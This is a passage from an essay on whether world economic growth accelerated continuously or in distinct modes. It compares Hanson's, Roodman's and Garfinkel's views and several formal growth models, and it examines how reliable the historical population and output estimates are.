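Defenders of growth modes can reply that the change was sharper within each country than in world output. Industry came first to Britain and the Netherlands, then to the rest of Europe and the countries Europeans had settled, then to Japan and later to much of Asia. If each country switched quickly but at a different time, world growth would still speed up gradually. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel says he sees no reason for world output to follow a sum of two exponentials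 during such an uneven spread. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but it also removes much of the support that Hanson's fit could give, because the idea then doesn't require his curve to match the transition.

Hanson tested the model by refitting it to only the data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the next hundred years, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The CES version, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it had industry becoming dominant in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. The plain sum's success is impressive, though Hanson already knew how the century had gone when he chose the form of both versions.

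Each version also has eight adjustable parameters, compared with four in Roodman's equation. Christiano argues in the same discussion that a model with more parameters deserves less initial credence in any particular setting of them, so a somewhat closer fit isn't enough reason to prefer it. Hanson also doesn't specify how the errors behave, which Roodman considers necessary for a proper test. Fitting Hanson's curves to histories simulated from Roodman's equation would be a useful check. If they fit those histories as well as they fit the actual data, the apparent modes could be a product of the method.

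### Changes that arrived together

Some defenders of growth modes rely less on estimates of output than on other changes in society. As countries industrialised, people moved into cities and began to have fewer children, governments became less authoritarian and sexual morals loosened. The move from foraging to farming also changed many parts of life together. If growth had only risen gradually along a long-run trend, it would be surprising that so much of society changed within the same few centuries.

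Garfinkel makes a similar case about production. Before the modern era, most output came from farms. Plants and animals supplied most of the energy, and goods and news travelled no faster than wind or animals could carry them. Nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, many modern legal and financial institutions didn't exist, few people believed in material progress, and organised research played almost no part in growth. He thinks some of these differences help explain why modern economies can grow faster.

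Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain. If seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, their combined effect is gradual. A jump requires a reason for all of them to change together. Garfinkel answers that historians can establish that the causes changed together without knowing why, and that some probably triggered others. For example, high wages encourage employers to pay for labour-saving machines, and the machines then make further research worthwhile.

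The cluster of changes is good evidence that industrial societies differ in kind from farming ones, but weaker evidence about the rule that growth follows. Some of the changes may be results of growth. Kremer's single-rule model, for instance, also produces rising incomes followed by falling birth rates, so a cluster of changes can appear without a change in the rule.

Christiano finds the argument for a break more convincing for farming. A society's food is what it finds plus what it grows. The amount it can find fluctuates without much of a trend, but the amount it can grow increases as people improve their crops and methods. Total food therefore starts to grow faster once farming supplies a large part of it, as total output did in the two-sector example.

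Another argument is that each transition was short compared with the doubling time of the economy before it. Farming took several thousand years to become the main source of growth, while the hunting economy had taken 224,000 years to double. Industry transformed growth within about three centuries, while the farming economy had taken around 900 years to double. AI Impacts found a similar jump in estimates of world output, which doubled between 4000 and 3000 BCE after every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. The contrast for farming would hold even if the early dates were badly wrong. If the foraging population started to grow around 200,000 BCE instead of two million, its doubling time would fall to roughly 22,000 years, which is still much longer than the transition.

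The elevenfold rise in the growth rate between 1500–1700 and 1870–1913 took less than one doubling time at the earlier rate. Smooth hyperbolic growth with Roodman's B of 0.55 takes longer, about 2.4 times the initial doubling time, to become ten times as fast. This difference counts in favour of growth modes, although a run of good luck on an accelerating trend could also have shortened the time.

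### Were the later modes there from the start?

Roodman objects that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every later mode had already begun two million years ago, among our ape-like ancestors. Farming and industry would have been growing even then, but would have been too small for anyone to notice.

The fitted numbers make this hard to accept. In the plain sum, the industry term doubles every 15 years throughout history and becomes the largest term in 1903. If we trace it backwards using Roodman's output figures, the world's entire industrial sector would have produced less than one person's subsistence until about 1430. In 10,000 BCE, its output would have been its 1903 output divided by a number with about 240 digits, which is too small to correspond to any real activity.

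The sum also fixes the date of each transition in advance. If a plague in the fourteenth century had halved both the farming sector and the tiny industrial one, their ratio would have stayed the same, so industry would still have overtaken farming in the same year. In Roodman's model, the plague would have delayed the takeoff. He thinks a theory of growth should work this way, with the present state of the economy determining how it changes next.

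Roodman accepts that one can derive Hanson's sum from a set of linear equations, but Hanson doesn't use them as a theory of growth. Economists have also built about a dozen models in which people divide their labour or investment between two ways of producing, but they designed most of them to reproduce the industrial revolution, not a whole series of transitions. Roodman knows of no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes, though he finds it quite plausible that growth has happened that way.

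Hanson had already considered why an economy capable of faster growth wouldn't have grown that fast before. His answer is that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, population density or level of technology. In another version, a larger economy produces more attempts to discover a new mode, so the discovery becomes likely at roughly a certain size, but its exact date depends on luck. A chart of growth against size should then look like a staircase, with each step starting where the economy became large enough for the next mode.

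This answer removes the absurdly small industrial sector of the Stone Age, but it also changes the model. The sum of exponentials contains no thresholds, so Hanson's fit doesn't test whether they exist. With thresholds, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, as it does for Roodman, and a plague that shrank the economy could delay the next mode. The two views would then differ only on whether the growth rate rises with size in a few large steps or continuously. The record of world output contains two such steps, which are very few for distinguishing a stepped rise from a continuous one with noise.

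Thresholds also don't explain why each mode should be about a hundred times faster than the last. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any regular pattern. It also suggests that better data might show continuous acceleration in some periods and distinct modes in others.

The threshold idea can be tested by checking whether separate regions made the same transition at a similar scale. *Growth Mode Jump Example*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a study in *Science* that made this comparison. The researchers wanted to explain why art, musical instruments and complex tools appeared at different times in different places, and sometimes disappeared again. In their simulations, groups kept difficult skills only if they had enough contact with other groups to copy them. Isolated groups lost skills, as later happened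 in Tasmania. Genetic estimates suggested that Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa had similar population densities when these skills first appeared in each region.

Hanson presents this as an example of a new mode becoming possible once an old one has reached a certain level. But he notes that the new skills didn't clearly make the human population grow faster until farming began, tens of thousands of years later. He leaves open whether farming needed a higher density or a larger stock of earlier inventions.

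## The view that modern growth was a single transition

Hanson's growth modes require at least two jumps, and the data on the earlier one are thin. A more cautious view includes only the jump that nobody disputes, a single transition from slow to fast growth around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel came to favour this view in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, after examining the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy since the start of farming. He distrusts most of the early population figures, and even taking them at face value, he found no clear sign in those from before about 1750 that growth rose with population.

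The early figures matter so much because tests that include the modern period can mislead. Suppose an economy doesn't grow until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Its growth rate is zero while it is small and 2% once it is larger, so a regression of growth on size will give a B above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once. Garfinkel thinks a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits a quantity whose growth has recently risen. Roodman replies that Kremer also checked whether the errors around his curve were independent of one another, which they generally wouldn't be if the curve had the wrong shape.

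Garfinkel later called his alternative a "phase transition", in which growth was slow until a barrier fell, the economy reached a tipping point, or a new feedback loop started. He leans towards this idea, though he admits it is vaguer and less elegant than a single accelerating trend.

### Growth before the transition

Even if modern growth was a single transition, the economy could have grown in different ways before it. The simplest possibility is periods of steady exponential growth, as in Hanson's model. Growth may instead have followed S-curves, in which the growth rate rises sharply after a breakthrough, then falls as people use up the opportunities it created, until the next breakthrough.

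Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, argues that the gains from every individual improvement eventually run out. The first few hundred farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain enormously, later ones gain less, and the gains end once every farm has a tractor. Similarly, a government can't cut tariffs below zero, and a conqueror eventually runs out of land to conquer. Growth looks exponential when many improvements follow closely on one another, as they have for the past two or three centuries, and looks stagnant when they are far apart. Howes adds that a brilliant improvement to manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. Growth before 1700 could therefore have been slow even with quite a lot of invention.

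Garfinkel thinks it more likely that early growth followed no particular curve, but that something kept it below a low maximum. Populations surged for a century or two and then stalled or shrank. For example, China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, by one rough estimate. Income per person in China in 1000 may have been about the same as in England in 1700, and Garfinkel has seen a claim that China then made about as much iron and steel as Europe did seven centuries later. But the Song surge ended without an industrial revolution.

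He suspects that scarce energy was an important part of the limit on growth. To make or move something, people had to eat plants, feed them to animals or burn them. Wind and water helped, but a waterwheel could power only what stood next to it. Land was another limit. Coal and steam eased both limits, because a factory needs little land and its fuel comes from underground.

If such a ceiling existed, the surges of 1000 BCE should have been about as fast as those of 1000 CE, whereas if growth rises with size, the later surges should have been faster on average. Apart from this test, disorderly growth is hard to disprove, because it is consistent with almost any sequence of booms and collapses. Christiano objects that such a loose description doesn't help predict when growth will next speed up. Garfinkel accepts this and thinks it may be right to conclude that we don't know.

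### Why the causes might have moved together

Farming and industrial economies differ in their energy, transport, education, institutions and research. Christiano objects that so many separate causes should produce gradual change, and Garfinkel answers that the causes were linked. Linked causes can produce a much faster change. Suppose seven changes each raise the growth rate by a third, multiplying it by about 7.5 in total. If they occur at random times over a thousand years, the growth rate rises in small steps about 140 years apart on average. If each one brings on the next within 30 years, the whole rise takes less than two centuries.

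Garfinkel's example of such a chain comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade brought England a boom, especially in textiles, and English wages became unusually high. This gave employers a reason to pay for labour-saving machines. A machine that costs £20 a year to run and replaces one worker saves money if the worker earns £30, but not if he earns £15. England also had large, accessible coal reserves, and people already burned coal in place of wood, so running a machine cost less there than in other places with high wages. Jobs in trade and manufacturing also encouraged more people to learn to read and calculate.

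Together, these conditions made it worthwhile to develop steam technology and, later, to organise research. Growth had depended on trade and would probably have faded, but invention could now sustain it. Other countries then adopted the new methods. In this account, energy, education and research changed in the same period because all three changes followed from the trade boom and the high wages it created.

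Christiano doubts that fossil fuels fit the timing of the acceleration, since world growth rose before people burned much coal. Garfinkel agrees that coal mattered little until the nineteenth century. He attributes much of the growth between 1500 and 1800 to wider trade and to crops from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuitable for wheat or rice. Christiano replies that if earlier conditions had already produced a great acceleration, he mostly wants to understand and forecast that acceleration.

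This objection is serious because growth in world output nearly tripled between 1500–1700 and 1700–1820 in Roodman's series, so a tipping point in the nineteenth century leaves much of the rise unexplained. Garfinkel can treat the new crops as a lucky accident just before the transition. But he concedes that the accident could count as a result of technological progress, since Europeans needed ocean-going ships to fetch the crops.

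The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received half of the 2025 economics prize, starts his explanation with knowledge instead of wages. The Nobel Prize paper summarises his account. Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something, as in a recipe or a technical drawing, from knowing why it works. Before the industrial revolution, craftsmen mostly had recipes, while mathematicians and natural philosophers worked separately from them. Without understanding why methods worked, people found them hard to improve, and inventors wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines.

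Scientific knowledge and practical know-how began to support each other in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, as scientists insisted on exact measurement and repeatable experiments. Discoveries about air pressure and vacuums helped engineers improve the steam engine, and steelmakers benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. Mokyr thinks sustained growth began in Britain because it had many artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products. It also had a parliament where interest groups could compromise, so those who stood to lose from new technology had less power to block it.

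If Mokyr is right, the process behind growth changed when feedback between science and craft, which had barely existed before, became a main source of progress. A defender of the long trend could answer that larger and better-connected populations were bound to produce this feedback eventually. The flat British and Swedish incomes before 1700 are consistent with both views, because Kremer's model also produces a long period of flat incomes.

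### Whether more people are enough

Garfinkel doubts the accelerating trend mainly because population seems too simple an explanation. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians generally think China made little technological progress in the same period. Kremer's theory is about when the world's growth takes off, not where, so it doesn't explain why Britain produced such a large share of the key inventions.

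Christiano is willing to treat the location of the industrial revolution as noise. China's population also grew very quickly in the eighteenth century, and he first suspected that China would have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. Garfinkel answers that this growth came largely from American crops and newly farmed land, with no sign that invention was speeding up. He cites estimates from *The Economic History of China* that the country's industrial sector halved between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. Christiano accepts that China was not close to an industrial revolution, but he thinks there is a good chance that it would have been innovating quickly again within another 500 years, a small delay on a chart that covers 10,000 years. They are partly answering different questions, since a historian wants to know why Britain industrialised around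 1800, while a forecaster may only need to know that some country would probably have industrialised within the millennium.

Differences in growth between modern countries are another argument for barriers. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, although the two countries started out alike in many ways. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth far below what is possible, and growth can surge once they change. Garfinkel suggests that before the industrial revolution every country faced barriers of this kind, along with others that even poor countries no longer face, such as having no richer countries to copy.

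He also gives a deliberately unfair example in which the Earth was much larger in 10,000 BCE and supported as many foragers as there were people in 2020. If early discoveries were even slightly easier to make than later ones, Kremer's theory implies that these foragers would soon have innovated much faster than people do today.

Roodman replies that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, since both affect how much a society can produce from the same resources. More people may mean more societies that try out different arrangements, and others can copy the successful ones. Garfinkel doubts that institutions accumulate the way ideas do. The Korean case supports him to some extent, because good institutions didn't cross the border even though their benefits were obvious. But barriers that hold back one country for decades could still average out across the world over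 several thousand years.

### Theories that produce a take-off

In several formal economic models of the transition, people follow the same rules before and after it. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil 1997) describes three regimes. In the Malthusian regime, population growth absorbs every gain in output. In the post-Malthusian regime, incomes rise, but families still respond by having more children. In the modern regime, incomes rise quickly and families have fewer children. The shift to smaller families is called the demographic transition.

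Western Europe's history fits this sequence. Its total output grew by 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6% a year between 1700 and 1820, and population growth absorbed two-thirds of that growth in both periods. It absorbed 40% of output growth between 1820 and 1870 and only 20% between 1929 and 1990.

In the model, parents choose between having more children and educating each child better. Education is worth little when technology hardly changes, because children can learn everything they need by watching their parents, but it becomes valuable when technology changes quickly. A better-educated population improves technology faster, and so does a larger one.

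A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the feedback. Suppose parents provide no schooling while technology improves by less than 5% a generation. For each percentage point above 5, they provide one year of schooling, up to a maximum of three. Each year of schooling adds two points to the next generation's rate of improvement. If population alone produces a rate of 4.9%, nobody goes to school and the rate stays at 4.9%. If population grows enough to raise the rate to 5.1%, parents provide a tenth of a year, and the rate rises over successive generations from 5.1% to 5.3%, 5.7%, 6.5%, 8.1% and 11.1%. A tiny increase in population therefore more than doubles the rate of improvement, with no change in the rules.

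Fast growth can also start early by luck. If population alone produces a rate of 3%, but one generation happens to receive three years of schooling, the rate rises to 9%, which is enough to justify three years for the next generation too. Galor and Weil mention that a shock could move an economy into fast growth in this way, but they don't develop the idea. Chance could then determine which country takes off first, while population growth makes a take-off somewhere inevitable.

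Faster progress has two effects on family size. It makes parents richer, so they can afford more children, but it also encourages them to have fewer and spend more time educating each one. The first effect is stronger while people are poor, so population growth rises at the start of the take-off and falls later. English records fit the later part of this account. People born in 1801–05 received 2.3 years of schooling on average, and those born about a century later received 9.1. Births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But most of the increase in schooling came after industrialisation had begun, so education is a better explanation for why growth continued than for why it started.

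Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, leave out any feedback from population to invention. People in their model can produce the same good on farms, which need land, or in factories, which don't. Productivity rises at a fixed rate in both, by about 0.09% a year on farms and 1.2% a year in factories. At first, factories are so unproductive that nobody could make a profit from one. A factory becomes profitable when

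γ^t > (r/θ)^θ · (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

Here γ^t is the productivity of factories after t generations, w is the wage, r is the cost of renting capital and θ is the share of factory income that goes to capital. The right-hand side measures the cost of labour and capital, which stays constant in the farming economy because population growth keeps wages from rising. The left-hand side grows by about half in each 35-year generation, so it must eventually exceed the right-hand side.

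In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, population and output both grow by a constant 0.3% a year before the economy switches away from land-using production. Three generations after the switch begins, less than 1% of workers and capital remain in the land-using sector. Land then no longer limits production, and income per person eventually grows by about 2% a year. The model also implies that land loses value relative to output, as happened in the United States, where farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

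The model explains a sudden change well, but it assumes the rate of modern growth rather than explaining it. Factory technology must improve by 1.2% a year for centuries before anyone uses it. If factories first became profitable around 1800, their technology in 1250 would have been about 700 times less productive, and the model doesn't explain who was improving it in the meantime. Roodman's objection to Hanson's invisible early industrial sector also applies here. The model also conflicts with Allen's account, in which high wages lead firms to adopt machines sooner, because factories in the model need workers and higher wages therefore delay them if nothing else changes.

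Jones keeps the link between population and ideas, and he adds the rewards that inventors receive. The number of new ideas in each period is

ΔA = δ·R^λ·A^φ

where R is the number of people looking for ideas and A is the stock of existing ideas. The exponents λ and φ determine how much additional researchers and earlier ideas help, and δ is a constant. Ideas and population increase each other as in Kremer's model, but as wages rise, parents lose more pay for each hour they spend on children, and they eventually have fewer.

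For incomes to keep rising, new ideas must raise output per person faster than crowding more people onto the same land lowers it. This requires λσ/(1−φ) to be greater than 1−β, where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output and β how strongly additional labour does. While incomes are near subsistence, the same inequality determines whether population growth speeds up as population rises. In this model, then, the population growth of an economy capable of modern growth would have been speeding up long before its incomes rose.

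Jones's simulated economy produces 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the twentieth century as in 25,000 BCE. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and help from earlier ideas for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from an increase in the share of output that goes to inventors, through patents, prizes and other forms of property rights. Jones adjusted this share so that the model would match historical population exactly. The factor of 245 therefore includes whatever the rest of the model doesn't explain, and isn't a direct measurement of what inventors earned.

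He finds that something like an industrial revolution is inevitable for a range of plausible settings, though its date depends heavily on which settings are used. Without the improvement in property rights during the twentieth century, it would have come more than 300 years later. He contrasts this with a model by the economist Robert Lucas, in which growth doesn't take off unless something outside the model raises the return on acquiring skills.

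| Model | What drives progress | What starts the take-off | Growth in output beforehand | Does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Population and education | Population grows large enough to make schooling worthwhile | Slowly accelerating | No |
| Hansen and Prescott | Fixed rates of improvement | Factories become profitable | Constant | No |
| Jones | Population, earlier ideas and rewards for inventors | Ideas outrun the limits of land, sooner if rewards improve | Slowly accelerating | Only the share that inventors receive |

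These models show that a transition and a long acceleration are compatible. If better data showed no acceleration before 1700, that would count against the models of Galor and Weil and of Jones, as well as Kremer's, and only Hansen and Prescott's would fit. If the data did show an early acceleration, there could still have been a distinct transition later.

Whether such a transition counts as a break depends on which rule has to change. In Hansen and Prescott's model, preferences, technology and policy follow the same equations throughout. But someone who saw only the output figures would see growth move from one constant rate to another, and would reasonably conclude that the rule linking growth to the size of the economy had changed.

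### Take-off from a balancing point

Roodman's simulation, in which a tiny difference in starting values decided between take-off and decline, has neither a second technology nor a threshold for education. Output in the simulation is

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3

where A is technology, K is capital, P is population and H is skills. The economy invests 25% of its output in capital, 20% in sustaining people, 4% in skills and 2.5% in technology. As technology improves, investment in people becomes slightly less effective and investment in skills slightly more so, which represents parents choosing to have fewer and better-educated children. Each year the economy also loses 3% of its capital, 2% of its people and skills, and 0.1% of its technology.

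At one combination of the four inputs, investment exactly replaces these losses and the economy stands still. A slightly larger economy more than replaces its losses and grows, while a slightly smaller one can't replace them all and shrinks, so both move further from the balancing point. With Roodman's settings, a small departure from that point doubles only about every 215 years. An economy that comes close to it can therefore appear to stand still for many centuries before it takes off or collapses.

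Roodman chose the higher starting value to make the take-off come around 1800, so the date isn't a prediction. The long wait before take-off also requires a starting point extremely close to the one that separates growth from decline, and random shocks would soon have pushed a real economy away from that point. Galor and Weil's model doesn't need such a precise start, because slow population growth brings the economy to its threshold. The simulation is best understood as an illustration of what a fixed rule can produce, not a description of the past 10,000 years.

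### Why growth would settle down afterwards

After Roodman's simulated economy takes off, it grows faster and faster without limit. An account of modern growth as a single transition must explain why the acceleration stops. Hansen and Prescott assume that factory technology improves at a constant rate. In Galor and Weil's model, growth becomes steady only if population stops growing; otherwise, education and technological progress keep speeding up. In Jones's model, the long-run growth of income depends on population growth, so income would eventually stop growing if population did.

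Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the other half of the 2025 prize, give a different reason. In their 1992 model, firms invest in research because a better product gives them a temporary monopoly. The longer a firm expects to stay ahead, the more it invests. But when every firm does more research, each leader loses its position sooner, which makes research less attractive. The balance between these two forces determines how fast the economy grows. According to the Nobel Prize paper, more than a tenth of American firms close each year and about as many open, yet growth in the whole economy has been remarkably stable.

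The balance explains how steady growth can come from constant upheaval among firms. Kremer and Garfinkel disagree on a separate question, whether the balanced rate would rise in a larger economy with more people available to do research. According to the prize paper, growth could stop again if a few companies came to dominate their markets, if governments restricted academic freedom, or if groups that expected to lose from new technology blocked it.

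## Whether the figures for the years before 1500 can bear the argument

Good figures for the years between the two revolutions would show whether growth was already speeding up, and so rule out some theories of the take-off. But few governments counted their people before the nineteenth century, and nobody measured world output. Researchers have had to estimate population and output, and most of their estimates go back to the same few books.

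### Where the population figures come from

Kremer and Roodman take most of their early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Hanson's figures for 10,000 BCE onwards also come from it, by way of De Long. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. The pair acknowledged having almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages and none for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century. Their estimates for Burma start in 400 BCE, but their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

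They seem to have filled the gaps in several ways. They worked backwards from the earliest census. This can give good results if records of births, deaths and migration survive, but for most countries those records don't. They also estimated how many people a country's kind of economy could support. If they knew nothing about a country, they often copied the growth of a similar one. For example, they gave Afghanistan half the population of Iran in every year before 1900. In their figures, 35% of countries exactly double their population between the years 1 and 1000.

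England's unusually good records offer a check on the atlas. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841 census and used births and deaths to reconstruct the population back to 1541. They found that it grew by 0.5% a year between 1600 and 1650 and then shrank by 0.07% a year until 1700. The atlas gives annual growth rates of 0.32% and 0.26% for the same two periods, so it misses half a century of stagnation.

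The evidence is weaker for earlier periods. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel reports that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Kremer's regression treats each of these figures as a separate observation, although together they contain no more information than that paragraph.

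For dates before 10,000 BCE, Kremer and Roodman use three estimates that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in one million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Deevey's figure for 300,000 BCE is an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre multiplied by 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land. Hanson replaced these "forty year old speculations" with two newer estimates, but Roodman doubts that they are better. One comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, and that group may have been much smaller than the total population. The other, half a million people, uses Deevey's method and appears to contain an arithmetical error, because the area and density its author gives imply 9.65 million people, more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BCE.

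Climate researchers often use the History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which combines estimates of past population and land use. Its 2017 version relied on McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other survey for early populations, so it isn't an independent check. Roodman saw no sign that it added new information about those populations. Klein Goldewijk (2025) released version 3.5, with updated population estimates, in *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)*. According to the Copernicus Land Change Lab at Utrecht University, this version also draws on radiocarbon dates for the start of farming in Eurasia. Such dates can improve a map of where people farmed but don't show how many people there were.

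Published world totals rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date, but they are not independent. Roodman explains that authors copied and adjusted one another's figures, and McEvedy and Jones said that they had chosen theirs partly to agree with earlier work. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background report for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, calls the method behind one of the earlier datasets "educated guess-work". Estimates that start from the surviving evidence differ far more. *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), a post on the blog Book and Sword, notes that serious estimates of the Roman Empire's population under Augustus differ by a factor of three, and those for the Americas in 1492 by a factor of twenty.

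### Where the income figures come from

Researchers estimate output by multiplying population by income per person. Most use the work of the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated average world income at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, in 1990 dollars. For population before 1500 he relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones, changing only 23% of their country figures for the year 1000. Errors in their atlas therefore carry over into his estimates of output.

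*Maddison Project Database 2023* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) extends Maddison's work to 169 countries and to 2022. It starts in the year 1, but its coverage of the early centuries is sparse. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the database includes income estimates for 13 countries that reach back centuries before the industrial revolution. The Centre concludes that growth occurred only in pockets before 1820 and that the world economy began to accelerate after that date. In Roodman's series, growth in total output accelerated more than a century earlier, mainly because population growth did.

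To compare incomes across countries, researchers also need a benchmark, a year for which they know how prices differed between those countries. They work backwards from it using each country's growth rate. An error in the benchmark makes a country look too rich or too poor in every earlier century, but leaves its growth rate unchanged. Bolt and van Zanden (2025), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, examine the biases that come from using 1990, 2011 or several benchmark years.

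Roodman had to add two assumptions of his own. He set the earliest incomes at $400 a person, and he filled the gaps between Maddison's early dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The second assumption makes average world income fall from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, even though historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

De Long had used a different method to extend output estimates back to one million BCE. He found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied this relationship to Kremer's population figures. Roodman objects that the relationship comes from a period when economies were escaping Malthusian limits, so it may not hold for earlier eras. De Long's method gives a substantial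 rise in income during the first millennium, whereas Maddison later estimated a slight fall.

De Long also multiplied output growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods, but he made no such allowance for earlier centuries. If he spread this adjustment evenly over the two centuries, it doubled the rise in output over the twentieth century. That would explain nearly all of the difference between the 37-fold rise in Hanson's data and the 17-fold rise in Roodman's.

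| Figure | How researchers obtained it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| World population since 1900 | National censuses | Mostly counts |
| English population, 1541–1841 | A census and records of births and deaths | Inference from records |
| Roman population under Augustus | Competing readings of surviving census figures | Disputed inference |
| World population in 300,000 BCE | An assumed density multiplied by an area | Inference from an assumption |
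| World income in 10,000 BCE | Set at $400 a person | Convention |
| World income between Maddison's early dates | Assumed to move with population | Convention |

Even modern population counts can be poor. Garfinkel recalls that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

### Guinnane's criticism and the defence of the data

Guinnane concludes that results are unreliable if they depend on the atlas. His main targets are studies that compare countries. The economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, who wrote such studies, had defended their use of the atlas in 2011, arguing that it and Maddison's income figures were unparalleled and had become the standard sources. Guinnane replies that this doesn't show that the data meet any particular standard of accuracy.

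Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, who studied whether the potato increased population in Europe, Asia and Africa, argued that random errors in the population figures make their results less precise but don't push them in either direction. This is true only if the errors are unrelated to the true populations, but McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small ones. Many of the African figures in the study also came from regional totals that researchers had divided among modern countries. When Guinnane removed those countries, the estimated effect of the potato was no longer clearly different from zero.

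A world total avoids the problem of dividing regions into countries. Errors for separate countries can also cancel when added together, but only if the errors are independent. McEvedy and Jones often gave many countries the same growth rate, so if they guessed wrong about one, they probably guessed wrong about the others in the same direction.

Random errors wouldn't necessarily create a false acceleration, so errors that follow a pattern are the greater danger. If the population estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks faster than it was. Small populations then appear to grow quickly, which tends to hide any link between larger size and faster growth.

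### Theory built into the data

McEvedy and Jones put world population in the year 1 at 170 million, about 100 million below the accepted figure for the year 1000. They defended this low figure by saying that it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees best describes mankind's population growth". Kremer later tested a theory of population growth on data that included this figure, which McEvedy and Jones had defended with an assumption about how population grows.

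On the atlas's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year in the ten thousand years before the year 1 and by about 0.046% a year in the next thousand. With about 270 million people in both the year 1 and the year 1000, growth would have been 0.042% a year in the first period and zero in the second. A thousand years without growth would fit the surges and stalls that Garfinkel suspects better than a smooth acceleration. The lack of such a stall in the atlas is therefore poor evidence that none occurred.

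Combining sources can produce the opposite error. A US Census Bureau table appears to show population surging in the centuries before 400 BCE. In *World population 500BC*, Collins found that the Bureau had taken the figure for 400 BCE from the demographer Jean-Noël Biraben and the figures for neighbouring dates from McEvedy and Jones. When he separated the two sources, the surge became a gentle rise.

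Some estimates are circular in another way. If an author infers a country's population from the kind of economy it had, the estimate can't then serve as evidence of how well the economy was doing. Maddison preferred the atlas's figures for Africa because they assumed "a more dynamic growth process", but neither he nor its authors had independent evidence of such growth. The same problem could make the data appear to support Hanson's growth modes. An author who assigns one population density to foragers and a higher one to farmers will find a jump in population wherever farming begins, even if the actual change was gradual.

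### How much depends on the year 1

Christiano showed how much a single early number can matter. In the standard estimates, world output grew about fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. Suppose it had grown at the same rate during the previous 10,000 years, which is 5.9 times as long. Output would then have risen by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

If world output had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did afterwards, Roodman's output figure for the year 1 would imply that the world in 10,000 BCE produced only enough to keep about 15,000 people at subsistence. That is far too few, because people already lived on every continent except Antarctica. Growth must therefore have been slower before the year 1 than after it, which means that it accelerated between the two revolutions.

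But suppose that the estimate for the year 1 is too low and that output only doubled between then and 1500. Christiano stops at 1500 because anyone who believes in two separate revolutions needs the modern rise to have begun by about that time. The same calculation now gives

2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

Roodman's series has output rising about 50-fold over those 10,000 years. The starting figure is so uncertain that a 100-fold rise is quite possible, in which case growth need not have accelerated at all. The answer changes so much because the growth rate compounds over 10,000 years. Halving the rate reduces total growth to roughly its square root, so a 13,000-fold rise becomes a rise of about 114-fold.

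Kremer's population figures are just as sensitive. They rise from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth increases from 0.037% in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 231 million, growth was about 0.04% a year in both periods, and if it was higher, growth slowed. The 231 million is only 36% above Kremer's figure, while HYDE's stated uncertainty for that date is 75% in either direction.

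Garfinkel also estimated B from the population figures up to 1700 alone and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values high enough to produce a substantial acceleration. He gives this result little weight because the data are poor. Christiano thinks such a regression is too sensitive to noise and prefers to compare long periods, but he accepts that the figure for the year 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He adds that discarding the figures for the years 1 to 1500 also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against a continuous acceleration.

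### Why Roodman's estimate hardly moves

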